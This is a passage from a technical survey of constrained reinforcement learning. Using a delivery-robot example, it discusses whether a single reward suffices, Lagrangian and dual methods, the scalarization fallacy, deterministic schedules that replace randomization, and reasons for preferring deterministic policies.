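These limits also matter for software that infers a reward from people's behaviour. Suppose an operator sends five ninths of parcels by the slow route to meet the 90 percent requirement, and the program assumes that the operator is maximizing a reward. The only rewards that fit make the two routes equally good. The program could not use them to work out what to do if the threshold or the arrival rates changed. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, calls for methods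 that can infer other kinds of objective, since many existing methods assume a Markov reward.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept these proofs and still deny that constrained tasks refute it. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs "do not always respect" their notion of goals and purposes. If a goal must satisfy the axioms, a preference that violates the independence axiom is not a proper goal, and the constraint describes poorly what someone wants.

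The route example gives this reply some support. Suppose the coin has landed on "fast". The robot must take a route that the operator ranks below the slow one, even though it could still take the slow one. An operator who takes the ranking seriously should want to overrule the coin. If the operator would rather let the robot take the fast route, then perhaps the operator considered a lost parcel bad but acceptable all along, and should have stated how bad.

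But some operators do have a threshold as their goal. A contract may promise that 90 percent of parcels arrive but set no price on any one of them. Such an operator can reasonably value a fast trip differently depending on the other trips, and it is not obvious that preferences about single trips should satisfy independence. Bowling and colleagues note that the independence axiom once made people skeptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. Defenders might answer that the contract is about the whole set of parcels, so the outcomes to compare are whole sets of deliveries. Preferences between those might satisfy independence, but then the reward must depend on the record of all deliveries rather than on each trip separately.

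Bowling and colleagues also object to Abel and colleagues' definition of a goal as a set of policies. If the goal specifies how to behave, the agent has little left to work out, and working out how to reach a goal is a large part of intelligence. This objection does not apply to constraints. Someone who writes "at least 90 percent" need not know that the answer is 5/9, and the agent has to work it out from the payoffs and arrival rates.

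Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. If it says that one reward is enough for any problem, constraints on expected totals contradict it. If it is advice to study single-objective problems first because that will bring faster progress, Szepesvári largely agrees, since methods for a single reward can serve as parts of methods for constrained problems. The constrained problem itself still needs two functions. For example, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) turns the reach-avoid problem into a constrained MDP with one function for the reward and another for the constraint.

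## The view that one reward suffices once the price of the constraint is right

Supporters of Lagrangian methods accept that a constrained problem starts with two functions, but they combine the two using a Lagrange multiplier, the "price" of the constraint, and then solve an ordinary MDP. The designer states only the threshold, and an algorithm finds the multiplier. At the right multiplier, the best total under the combined reward, minus a constant, equals the best value achievable under the constraint. But a solver can still return the wrong policy at that multiplier, so these methods need a further step to find the right one.

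### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian gives each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = V(r₀) + Σ λᵢ (V(rᵢ) − θᵢ),

where the values V are those of the policy π. A policy that exceeds a threshold earns a credit for the surplus, and one that misses it pays for the shortfall, both at the rate λᵢ. The thresholds are constants, so for fixed multipliers the policy that maximizes L is also the best policy in an ordinary MDP with the reward

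r₀ + λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ.

Let d(λ) be the maximum of L over all policies, and P* the highest payoff of any feasible policy. The best feasible policy has payoff P* and meets every threshold, so its credit is zero or more and its L is at least P*. Therefore d(λ) is an upper bound on P* for every choice of multipliers. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the amount by which that bound exceeds P*.

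The dual problem has only one unknown per constraint, however many states the MDP has. It is also convex. For each policy, L is a linear function of the multipliers, and d is the highest of these functions at each point, so a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe such a search. At each round, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for the current combined reward. The method then updates each multiplier:

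new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ − η(V(rᵢ) − θᵢ)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the policy misses the threshold and falls when the policy exceeds it. The designer never has to guess a weight, which is a real advantage given how rarely guessed penalties worked for Roy and colleagues.

### Why there is no gap

Paternain and colleagues prove that a constrained MDP has no duality gap, even though it is not convex in the action probabilities and nonconvex problems usually have a gap. The proof requires that rewards are bounded and that some policy strictly exceeds every threshold (Slater's condition). States and actions may be continuous.

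The proof generalizes the argument behind the bisection method of Schmid and colleagues. Occupancy measures form a convex set even when states and actions are continuous, so mixing two policies can achieve any combination of payoff and constrained totals on the line segment between theirs. The best payoff is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, so a straight line can touch its graph at the actual thresholds and lie on or above it everywhere else. The line's slope gives the multipliers, and because the line touches the graph, the bound equals P*. Slater's condition rules out a vertical line, so the multipliers are finite.

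Such mixtures usually randomize, so the proof does not extend to deterministic policies. A later section shows that these can have a duality gap. With finitely many states and actions, the result is ordinary linear-programming duality, which Altman's book applies to constrained MDPs, and it holds whenever a feasible policy exists.

Practical learners usually represent a policy with a neural network, which cannot match every policy exactly. Suppose the network can approximate any policy closely enough that, in each state, its action probabilities differ from the policy's by at most ε in total. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls below P* by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 times the constant, which grows with the size of the rewards and multipliers. They concede that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because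 these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

The gap can also return when the designer knows only a range for the transition probabilities and wants the guarantee to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. The transition probabilities that are worst for the payoff may not be the worst for the constraint, so no single occupancy measure determines both.

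### The tie at the right price

For the delivery robot, λ is the reward for each parcel that arrives. The fast route scores 10 + 0.80λ under the combined reward, and the slow route scores 4 + 0.98λ. Subtracting 0.90λ from the higher score gives the bound d(λ).

| Price λ | Fast route's score | Slow route's score | Solver returns | Bound on the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Fast | 10 |
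| 20 | 26 | 23.6 | Fast | 8 |
| 33 | 36.4 | 36.34 | Fast | 6.70 |
| 33.33 | 36.67 | 36.67 | Either | 6.67 |
| 34 | 37.2 | 37.32 | Slow | 6.72 |
| 50 | 50 | 53 | Slow | 8 |

The lowest bound is at λ = 33.33, where it is 36.67 − 33.33 × 0.90 = 6.67. This equals the payoff of the best policy, which takes the slow route with probability 5/9. The price is also useful to an operator negotiating the threshold, because raising the required arrival rate by one percentage point would lower the best payoff by a hundredth of 33.33, or 0.33.

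No price makes a solver return the best policy. The robot always goes fast just below 33.33 and always goes slow just above it. At 33.33 every mixture of fast and slow scores the same, so the reward doesn't favor odds of 5/9 over any others.

### The scalarization fallacy

The best constrained policy is always among the optimal policies for the combined reward when the constraint has the right weight. But the combined problem also always has a deterministic solution, which is wrong whenever the constraint requires randomization. Solving the combined problem therefore doesn't always solve the constrained one. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the inference that it does the scalarization fallacy. Szepesvári had already called the same argument "seriously flawed" in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

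Szepesvári explains the error with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does, so always playing rock is one of her best responses. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Bob has nothing to gain by switching only if Alice also picks each move with probability 1/3.

In a constrained MDP, the policy is in Alice's position and the multiplier in Bob's. One player picks the policy to make L large, and the other picks λ to make it small. For the delivery robot, with q the probability of the slow route,

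L = 10 − 6q + λ(0.18q − 0.10).

| Policy | L at λ = 0 | L at λ = 33.33 | L at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Slow with probability 5/9 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Always slow | 4 | 6.67 | 12 |

The three policies have the same L at λ = 33.33, but the other player can lower L for two of them by changing the price. Raising the price lowers L without limit for "always fast", and setting it to zero lowers L to 4 for "always slow". The mixture meets the threshold exactly, so its L is 6.67 at every price. A policy that is optimal at the right price therefore solves the constrained problem only if the other player cannot lower L by changing the price.

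Paternain and colleagues had concluded from the zero gap that the constrained problem and the problem with fixed weights are equivalent, because both trace the same curve of best trade-offs. This equivalence holds for the values, and their convergence theorem likewise concerns the dual value d(λ) rather than the policy the search holds when it stops. The same four researchers observe in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best multipliers do not always yield a best policy, even though the gap is zero.

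### Recovering the mixture when the model is known

If the transition probabilities are known, a planner can use the price to find the tied policies and then use the constraint to choose among them. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called CARL. In these problems, which have no discounting, the agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while keeping the expected totals of other costs, such as fuel or money, within limits. Earlier search algorithms solved a series of increasingly large linear programs, whereas CARL solves a series of ordinary shortest-path problems with one cost each, for which much faster methods exist.

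CARL first searches for the right multipliers, adjusting one at a time. It finds the best policy at a low value of the multiplier λ and at a high one. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and CARL moves to the value where the two lines cross. For the delivery robot, the lines are 10 − 0.10λ and 4 + 0.08λ, which cross at about 33.33. With several constraints, adjusting one multiplier at a time can stall before reaching the best combination. CARL can detect this because the policy it extracts then has a higher cost than the dual value, and it switches to a slower method that always converges.

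Next, CARL finds every action that is optimal at those multipliers. Ordinary planners keep only one best policy and stop once their estimates are accurate in the states it reaches. Their estimates elsewhere may be badly wrong, so they can miss a tie. CARL continues until its estimates are accurate in every state that any tied policy can reach.

In the last step, CARL finds the action probabilities by solving the flow equations using only the tied actions and requiring the main cost to equal the dual value. Constraints with positive multipliers become equations, while the others remain inequalities. For the delivery robot, the arrival requirement becomes 0.80 + 0.18q = 0.90, which gives q = 5/9.

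A search restricted to tied actions can still find the best constrained policy. At the right multipliers, no policy has a combined cost, net of the limits, below the constrained optimum. The best constrained policy reaches this minimum because it is feasible and so incurs no penalty for exceeding a limit. It is a mixture of deterministic policies, each of which must also reach the minimum and is therefore among the tied policies.

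Schmalz and Trevizan tested CARL on 1,290 problem instances, with 30 minutes and one processor core for each. The tasks included a drone that must rescue a survivor on limited fuel, elevators with a limit on each passenger's waiting time, and a printer with unreliable parts. CARL solved 1,264 instances, while the best earlier methods solved 808. On the problems where every method solved every instance, CARL was on average ten times as fast as the strongest competitor. It had to solve a mean of 6.7 ordinary problems per instance and never more than 30.

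CARL did worse in two of the five domains. With a single elevator, the search for the multipliers sometimes stalled, and the slower method ran out of time. When the printer's limit on failed parts was tight, an older method was faster because CARL's estimates of the remaining cost ignore the limits. On one problem, the older method took about 65 seconds and CARL took 601. Many of the instances were also easy in one respect. The solution had on average only 0.62 multipliers above zero, and in a driving domain nearly all solutions had none, which means the constraints did not raise the lowest achievable cost.

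Computing the odds also makes a planner less sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the model puts the fast route's delivery rate at 81 percent when it is really 80 percent. The price is then 6/0.17, or 35.29, and a robot that maximizes the combined reward at that price under the true rates always goes slow and earns 4. A planner that computes the odds from the same faulty model sends the robot by the slow route with probability 0.53. The robot then earns 6.82 and delivers 89.5 percent of parcels, which is slightly below the requirement but close to what the best policy achieves.

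### A reward that keeps changing

The price can also change from round to round, as in the game that Zahavy and colleagues propose. The policy player can use any ordinary reinforcement learning method to respond to each new reward. The solution is the average of the policies' occupancy measures over all rounds.

The delivery robot shows why averaging works. Suppose the arrival rates are known, the price λ starts at 0 and the step size η is 10. Each round of "always fast" misses the threshold by 0.10 and raises λ by 1, while each round of "always slow" exceeds it by 0.08 and lowers λ by 0.8. After 34 fast rounds λ reaches 34, and it then moves between 32.6 and 34.2 in a repeating cycle of five slow and four fast rounds. The policy in each round is wrong, but the share of slow rounds approaches the correct 5/9. After 1,000 rounds, that share is 53.7 percent and the average arrival rate is 0.897,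 still slightly below the threshold because of the fast rounds at the start.

The general guarantee is that the objective at the average exceeds its minimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's average regret is how much better, per round, its best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. For common methods, the sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Constraints add a difficulty because the price has no upper limit. The price player's best response to "always fast" would be an infinite price, so it has to move in steps instead.

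Zahavy and colleagues call reward "enough" in the sense that any algorithm that can maximize an ordinary reward can serve as a component of a method for the harder problem. This is valuable because designers can reuse decades of work on such algorithms. It is also consistent with the proof that no fixed reward has the right mixture as its only optimum. In the delivery game, the threshold of 0.90 determines when the price rises or falls, but it is not part of the reward in any single round. The game also produces a collection of policies, and to behave like their average, the agent must draw one at random before each run or rotate among them.

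*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps updating the price after training as well. The designer adds the price, or multiplier, to the state and trains one policy to respond optimally to every price. During operation, the agent updates the price from the rewards it collects. If some policy exceeds every threshold, the rewards are bounded and the agent's measurements are correct on average, then the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1. The expected long-run payoff is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size of the price updates and B is the largest possible difference between a constrained reward and its threshold in one step. The guarantee holds only while the updates continue, so the designer cannot stop them and keep the latest policy. Training is an ordinary problem with one reward, but meeting the constraints also requires the update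 rule, which the designer has to add separately.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

At thresholds where the delivery robot doesn't need to randomize, one fixed reward has the right optimum. A price of zero is enough at a threshold of 0.75, and any price above 33.33 is enough at 0.98. The designer doesn't need an exact price in such cases, because every price in a range has the same result.

Moskovitz and colleagues add that a fixed reward works approximately when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest achievable value, because one of the rewards dominates. With a threshold of 0.97, the robot's best policy takes the slow route 94 percent of the time and earns 4.33. With a fixed price of 40, the robot always takes the slow route and earns 4. That is a loss of 8 percent, compared with 40 percent at a threshold of 0.90.

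The experiment in the 2019 paper on the zero gap is a case of this kind. An agent on a grid had to reach a goal across one of two bridges. The unsafe bridge was on the shorter path, and the agent had to avoid it with probability 99 percent. When the solver found the exact best policy at each price, the gap nearly vanished and the agent learned to take the safe bridge. Always taking it is nearly optimal here, since the constraint allows the shortcut in only one run in a hundred. The experiment therefore supports the theorem about values but does not test whether the method can find a mixture when mixing would make a substantial difference.

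A fixed reward can also be enough when the agent has a continuous range of options. Suppose the delivery robot can choose any level of caution c between 0 and 1, with an arrival probability of 0.80 + 0.18c and a payoff of 10 − 6c². Each increase in caution lowers the payoff by more than the last, so mixing a reckless trip with a careful one is worse than making two moderately careful trips. The best policy is to set c = 5/9 every time, for a payoff of 8.15. At a price of 37.04, the combined reward is highest only at that level. Small errors in the price also do little harm. If the price is 5 percent too high, the robot chooses c = 0.583 and delivers 90.5 percent of its parcels, whereas a robot with only two routes would switch to always taking the slow one.

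## The view that a deterministic schedule can replace the coin

A robot with many parcels to deliver can divide them between two routes by following a rota instead of flipping a coin. Over a long series of trips, the rota achieves the same averages as the best random policy. On this view, a constraint can force an agent to vary its behaviour, but the variation need not be random. The argument holds for long-run averages when the agent can keep returning to the same choice, and for many discounted problems, but it doesn't help an agent that decides only once.

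### A rota for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot takes the slow route on five trips out of nine. On average, 5 × 0.98 + 4 × 0.80 = 8.1 of the nine parcels arrive, which is 90 percent, and the payoff per trip is (5 × 4 + 4 × 10)/9 = 6.67. The best random policy has the same averages. Researchers call such a rotation among deterministic policies time-sharing.

A counting rule can produce any other share q of slow trips. Before trip n, the robot counts its slow trips so far and goes slow if the count is less than qn. After trip n, the count is then at least qn and less than qn + 1. With q = 5/9, the expected arrival rate never falls below 0.90, and the average payoff over n trips falls short of 6.67 by less than 6/n.

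The rota's results also vary less than the coin's. Over 900 trips, a robot that flips a coin goes slow 500 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, while one that follows the rota goes slow exactly 500 times. The number of arrivals still varies because the robot can lose a parcel on either route, with a standard deviation of 8.6 under the rota and 9.0 under the coin.

This is consistent with the proof that the delivery robot has to randomize, because that proof was about a robot that makes one decision per run. Here all the trips belong to a single run, and the robot keeps track of its place in the rota.

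### Switching at returns to a fixed state

In a problem with many states, an agent that changes policy at an arbitrary moment starts the new policy in whatever state the old one reached, which may alter the averages. *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* (Altman and Shwartz, 1993) avoids this by letting the agent switch only when it reaches a predetermined state. If that state is always the same, the expected totals between consecutive visits to it don't depend on which policy came before.

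Let policy j have cycles with expected length τⱼ and expected total reward Rⱼ. If the agent runs nⱼ cycles of each policy in every round, its long-run average reward is

Σ nⱼRⱼ / Σ nⱼτⱼ.

The agent therefore has to account for cycle length. To divide its time equally between a policy with two-step cycles and one with six-step cycles, it should run three cycles of the first for each cycle of the second. Running equal numbers of cycles would give the second policy three quarters of the time.

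Altman and Shwartz show that, for criteria of the average-cost type, some time-sharing policy is optimal and easy to compute. When the number of states is finite, the same is true of per-state randomized policies. But time-sharing is more flexible, for example in adaptive problems, where the agent must learn about the system while controlling it. In some models with infinitely many states, optimal time-sharing policies are easy to compute even when no optimal per-state policy is available.

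### Steering by the running averages

A fixed rota requires the designer to know the right shares in advance. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) instead lets the agent choose its next policy based on its results so far. The designer specifies a target set of acceptable averages. For the delivery robot, this could be every pair with a payoff of at least 6.67 and an arrival rate of at least 0.90. Each time the agent returns to a reference state, it finds the point in the target set closest to its current averages. Until the next return, it follows a policy that earns as much as possible in the direction from those averages to that point. If the averages are already in the target set, it can follow any policy.

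Suppose the robot starts with a fast trip and counts each trip at its expected payoff and arrival rate:

| Trips so far | Average payoff | Average arrival rate | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | Slow |
| 2 | 7 | 0.89 | Slow |
| 3 | 6 | 0.92 | Fast |
| 4 | 7 | 0.89 | Slow |
| 5 | 6.40 | 0.908 | Fast |
| 6 | 7 | 0.89 | Slow |
| 7 | 6.57 | 0.903 | Fast |
| 8 | 7 | 0.89 | Slow |
| 9 | 6.67 | 0.90 | Either |

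The robot has gone slow on five of nine trips, although nobody programmed that share into it. If it counted actual arrivals instead, it would also make up for bad luck by going slow more often after losing several parcels.

The averages approach the target because each cycle pulls them towards it. After n cycles, one more cycle changes the averages by an amount of order 1/n. The pull shrinks the squared distance to the target by a fraction of the same order, while random variation adds only a term of order 1/n², so the distance tends to zero. Shimkin and Shwartz proved the underlying theorem in *Guaranteed Performance Regions in Markovian Systems with Competing Decision Makers* (1993), extending David Blackwell's 1956 result for repeated games. The theorem requires a state that the agent keeps returning to under every policy, with a bounded average squared time between returns.

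Earning as much as possible in one direction is an ordinary single-reward problem. Mannor and Shimkin therefore note that deterministic per-state policies are enough for steering when no opponent affects the outcome. The agent must remember its running averages but does not need to randomize.

An agent that doesn't know the best achievable payoff has to estimate it. For each direction in a grid, Mannor and Shimkin's algorithm learns the highest combined reward and uses it to compute an upper bound on the payoff. This is the Lagrangian bound d(λ), where λ is the ratio of the direction's two components. The algorithm then takes the lowest of these bounds as its target.

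The test used a queue with room for nine messages, where a new message arrived with probability 0.5 at each step. The controller earned a reward for empty places and could serve a message with probability 0.5 or 0.8, subject to a limit on the average service rate. With limits of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the algorithm estimated the best average reward at 3.45, 3.92 and 4.02. The averages typically settled close to the target but fluctuated because the algorithm occasionally tried a direction at random. The algorithm therefore used some randomness to find the schedule, although the schedule itself doesn't need any.

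Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) found in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* that two new steering algorithms performed substantially better than deterministic per-state policies.

### Schedules under discounting

Mannor and Shimkin left discounted totals for further study. With discounting, the order of trips in a rota matters because early trips count for more. If the robot keeps repeating the nine trips in the table and γ is 0.9, slow trips have a discounted share of 0.543 and the discounted arrival rate is 0.898, which misses the threshold. If it swaps the first two trips so that it starts with a slow one, the share rises to 0.560 and the arrival rate to just above 0.90.

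An exact result is available for one state and two actions. Let b_t be 1 if the robot goes slow on trip t and 0 if it goes fast, with t = 0 for the first trip. The discounted share of slow trips is

x = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ b_t.

A fixed schedule can produce every share from 0 to 1 if and only if γ is at least 1/2.

To prove that γ ≥ 1/2 is enough, let w_t be the share that the trips from t onward still have to supply, starting with w₀ = x. A slow trip supplies 1 − γ of it, and the later trips have a total weight of γ, so

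w_{t+1} = (w_t − (1 − γ) b_t) / γ.

The robot goes slow whenever w_t is at least 1 − γ. The next value then lies between 0 and (1 − (1 − γ))/γ = 1. If w_t is smaller, the robot goes fast, and the next value is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is at most 1 because γ is at least 1/2. So w_t stays between 0 and 1. After T trips, the schedule has supplied all of x except γᵀw_T, which tends to zero. Mathematicians call the result a greedy expansion of x, and at γ = 1/2 it is the ordinary binary expansion.

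If γ is below 1/2, no schedule can produce a share strictly between γ and 1 − γ, such as 1/2. A schedule that starts with a slow trip has a share of at least 1 − γ, and one that starts with a fast trip has a share of at most γ, even if every later trip is slow.

For a share of 5/9 at γ = 0.9, the robot goes slow whenever the share still due is at least 0.1. Before the first eight trips, this share is 0.556, 0.506, 0.451, 0.390, 0.323, 0.247, 0.164 and 0.071, so the robot goes slow on trips 1 to 7 and fast on trip 8. It stays on the fast route through trip 11. By trip 12 the share due has grown to 0.108, so the robot goes slow on that trip, and then not again until trip 37.

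This schedule meets the discounted requirement exactly, but few operators would want it. Only 9 of the first 37 trips are slow, so 84 percent of those parcels arrive on average. Other schedules have the same discounted share but spread the slow trips more evenly. For example, the robot can go slow whenever the share still due is at least 5/9. Under this rule, it alternates between slow and fast for ten trips and goes slow on the next two. The share still due stays between 0.50 and 0.62, so the discounted arrival rate from any trip onward is between 0.89 and 0.92.

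When γ is small, a robot that is not allowed to randomize has to overshoot the threshold. At γ = 0.4, the smallest share above 5/9 it can achieve is 0.6, by making one slow trip followed by fast ones, and this lowers the payoff from 6.67 to 6.40. At γ = 0.1 the payoff is 4.60, and at γ = 0, where only one trip counts, it is 4. With k actions instead of two, schedules can produce every combination of shares if and only if γ is at least 1 − 1/k. This bound is sufficient because the agent can always take the action with the largest share still due, which is at least 1/k.

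For problems with many states, Chen and Feinberg (2007), in *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes*, use dynamic programming to construct the best non-randomized policies under constraints on expected discounted costs. They prove that the optimal values for finite horizons converge to the infinite-horizon value as the horizon grows. The one-state proof suggests that working step by step is possible despite a constraint on the total because an agent that tracks what the remaining steps must still supply can plan them without knowing the rest of the past.

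Another option is to randomize very little. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* shows that, with several discount factors in the objective and constraints, any feasible problem has an optimal policy that eventually becomes deterministic and depends only on the state. Before that, the policy randomizes, but randomization adds no more actions in total than there are constraints, whereas a per-state policy may randomize at every visit forever. The delivery robot with γ = 0.9 could follow a policy of this form by going slow on the first seven trips, randomizing only on the eighth, where it goes slow with probability 0.71, and going fast afterward. The same method works for any γ, including values below 1/2.

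### Using chance that is already in the state

An agent that decides only once, like the robot that sorts its parcels by weight, still doesn't need a coin if its state varies continuously and at random. Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem covers discounted problems of this kind, as long as no single state has positive probability.

The idea behind such results is to use irrelevant detail in the state as a random number. Suppose weight does affect the payoff, so that sending only light parcels by the slow route would change the average. The robot could instead weigh each parcel very precisely and look only at the fraction of a gram. If it goes slow whenever that fraction is below 5/9, about five ninths of both the light and the heavy parcels go slow, which approximately reproduces the coin. Lyapunov's theorem, a 1940 result about measures, guarantees that some division of the states reproduces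 finitely many averages exactly.

The condition on the states is important. If the scale shows only 1, 2 or 3 kilograms, each for a third of the parcels, a rule based on weight can send none, one third, two thirds or all of them by the slow route. The robot must send two thirds to meet the threshold, which gives a payoff of 6.

Continuous states also create a technical difficulty, because the distributions over runs that non-randomized policies produce can converge to one that only a randomized policy could produce. Suppose a robot goes slow whenever the k-th binary digit of the parcel's weight is 1. As k grows, the joint distribution of weight and route approaches the one a fair coin flip would give, which no fixed rule based on weight can reproduce. *Compactness of the space of non-randomized policies in countable-state sequential decision processes* (2010) rules out such convergence when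 the states can be listed, by proving that the set of distributions that non-randomized policies produce is then compact.

### Carrying the multipliers in the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies a form of steering to problems in which the agent doesn't have to keep returning to one state. Its main example has three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The best it can do is spend a third of its time in each place, for example by flipping a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available actions. Repeating the fixed cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ does equally well without randomizing.

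This is the monitoring example from an earlier section, in which no weighting of the rewards makes the right behaviour the only optimal one. If time in R₀ has weight 1 and the other two weights are lower, the agent spends half its time in R₀. If either of the other weights is above 1, the agent settles in R₁ or R₂ forever.

Switching policies only at R₀ would not work either. A deterministic per-state policy that stays in R₁ never returns to R₀, and one that does return spends half of its time in R₀. The method therefore lets the agent switch policies after a fixed number of steps, wherever it is.

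As the previous section described, the agent learns one policy for all multipliers and keeps updating the multipliers while it operates, here after each block of steps. The thresholds affect behaviour only through these updates, so an operator can change the thresholds without retraining the agent.

If a multiplier starts at zero and never returns to it, its value after k blocks is

λ = η × k × (average shortfall so far),

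where η is the step size. The multiplier thus records how far the agent is behind, and the agent changes its behaviour when the record grows large enough. In the three-place example, it starts to stay in R₁ when the multiplier for R₁ passes 1 and is also the larger of the two.

The formula also bounds the average shortfall by λ/(ηk), so the long-run averages meet the thresholds unless λ keeps growing. By assumption, some policy exceeds every threshold. When λ is large, such a policy earns more combined reward than one that keeps falling short, so the agent makes up the shortfall and λ falls. The proof shows that the multipliers stay within a bounded range with probability as close to 1 as desired.

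A second version of the theorem allows the measurements in each block to be slightly biased. It requires a technical condition on the dual function and blocks long enough to keep the bias small, and it permits a slightly larger loss of payoff.

In a test on the three-place example, the agent ran 1,000 blocks of 10 steps with step size η = 0.5. Its policy in R₁ kept jumping between always staying and always leaving. The share of time in R₁ averaged exactly a third over all blocks but did not equal a third in any of the last 20. The general guarantee is much weaker at this step size, allowing a loss of roughly 0.1 from a best payoff of 1/3. A smaller η tightens the guarantee but makes the agent slower to correct a shortfall.

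In the second experiment, the agent moved around a continuous square field and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the agent ran 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. These requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, and the agent had no other payoff to maximize, so the experiment shows that the method can satisfy several constraints but not that it finds the best way to do so. The agent also drew its movements from a normal distribution, so its actions were still random.

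### A fixed reward with a record of violations

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, go a step further and keep the reward fixed. Their agent's state includes a number z, the total violation so far. Each step pays the original reward r plus

Φ(z before the step) − Φ(z after the step).

The function Φ is zero when the agent is not behind, and rises quadratically for small violations and linearly for large ones. Its slope acts as a multiplier that grows with z up to a maximum. A further violation is therefore penalized more when the agent is far behind, even though the reward function never changes. Over a whole run, the extra terms cancel except for a final penalty of Φ(z).

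The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with one reward, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. The algorithm therefore acts greedily on its current estimates. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because the policy has memory and solves the original problem only approximately. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total loss of reward and the total violation after T steps grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per step thus falls about tenfold when the run is a hundred times as long.

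The guarantee covers finite models in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good. The agent must know in advance how far some policy can exceed the threshold. It also needs a grid for z with spacing 1/√T and a range of 2T on each side, or about four million values for a run of 10,000 steps. Computation grows as a power of T, so the method is efficient in theory but could still be demanding in practice.

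### When a schedule cannot replace the coin

A schedule needs repeated decisions. If the delivery robot makes only one trip and its state contains no useful randomness, it must go slow and earn 4. With three trips it can go slow twice, for an average payoff of 6 and an arrival rate of 0.92. With ten trips it must go slow on six, for an average payoff of 6.40. The loss from not randomizing shrinks as the number of trips grows, but it may remain substantial if the requirement applies to a single trip or to each of a few short runs. If separate robots make one trip each, they can share a schedule only if someone coordinates them.

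Repeated decisions do not let a deterministic schedule replace the coin if the agent cannot return to earlier options. The dock robot, which cannot come back after leaving, met its long-run requirement by flipping a coin before the run. No schedule within a single run can match that result, because leaving at any fixed time gives a long-run average of zero at the dock.

A rota is also predictable. Suppose a thief can wait on only one of the two routes each day. If the robot flips a coin, the thief does best by always watching the slow route and meets the robot on five days out of nine. A thief who knows the rota meets the robot every day. Even without a thief, a customer who orders a parcel every ninth day always gets the same route.

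Steering can still work against an opponent, but it may again need random choices. In one of Mannor and Shimkin's examples, a greenhouse controller chose how to heat and humidify while an adversary chose the weather. No per-state policy could keep the average temperature and humidity in the target set whatever the weather did. A steering algorithm with nine directions pushed the averages towards the target in three sample runs of 100,000 steps. But each steering policy has to do well in a game where both sides move at once, and the best strategy in such games is often random.

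An operator can avoid some of this predictability with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions them as a way to make random decisions reproducible. The sequence is a deterministic schedule for anyone who has the seed. If the generator is suitable and the seed is secret, the thief could not work out the next route even after watching many earlier trips.

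## The view that policies should be deterministic even at a loss

A pseudorandom generator makes a robot's choices reproducible, but it gives a customer no reason why one parcel took the risky route and another did not. Szepesvári points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that accountability and explainability therefore remain a problem. Some designers prefer a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, even if it earns less than the best random one. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, limit their search to such policies for agents with scarce resources. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, collect the usual reasons, which range from medical ethics and aviation rules to the difficulty of coordinating several agents that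 all act at random. (A later section examines the ethical and legal reasons.)

People who hold this view accept that a deterministic policy can do worse than a randomized one. Schmalz and Trevizan give the example of an agent that must travel from A to B at the lowest cost in money, using at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time.

| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
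| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

If the limits apply to expected totals, the policy with the lowest expected cost goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average, it costs 2.6 and uses 4.2 units of fuel and 5 of time. The only deterministic policy within both limits is to go at medium speed, which costs 7. Schmalz and Trevizan write that people would prefer this deterministic policy in many practical applications.

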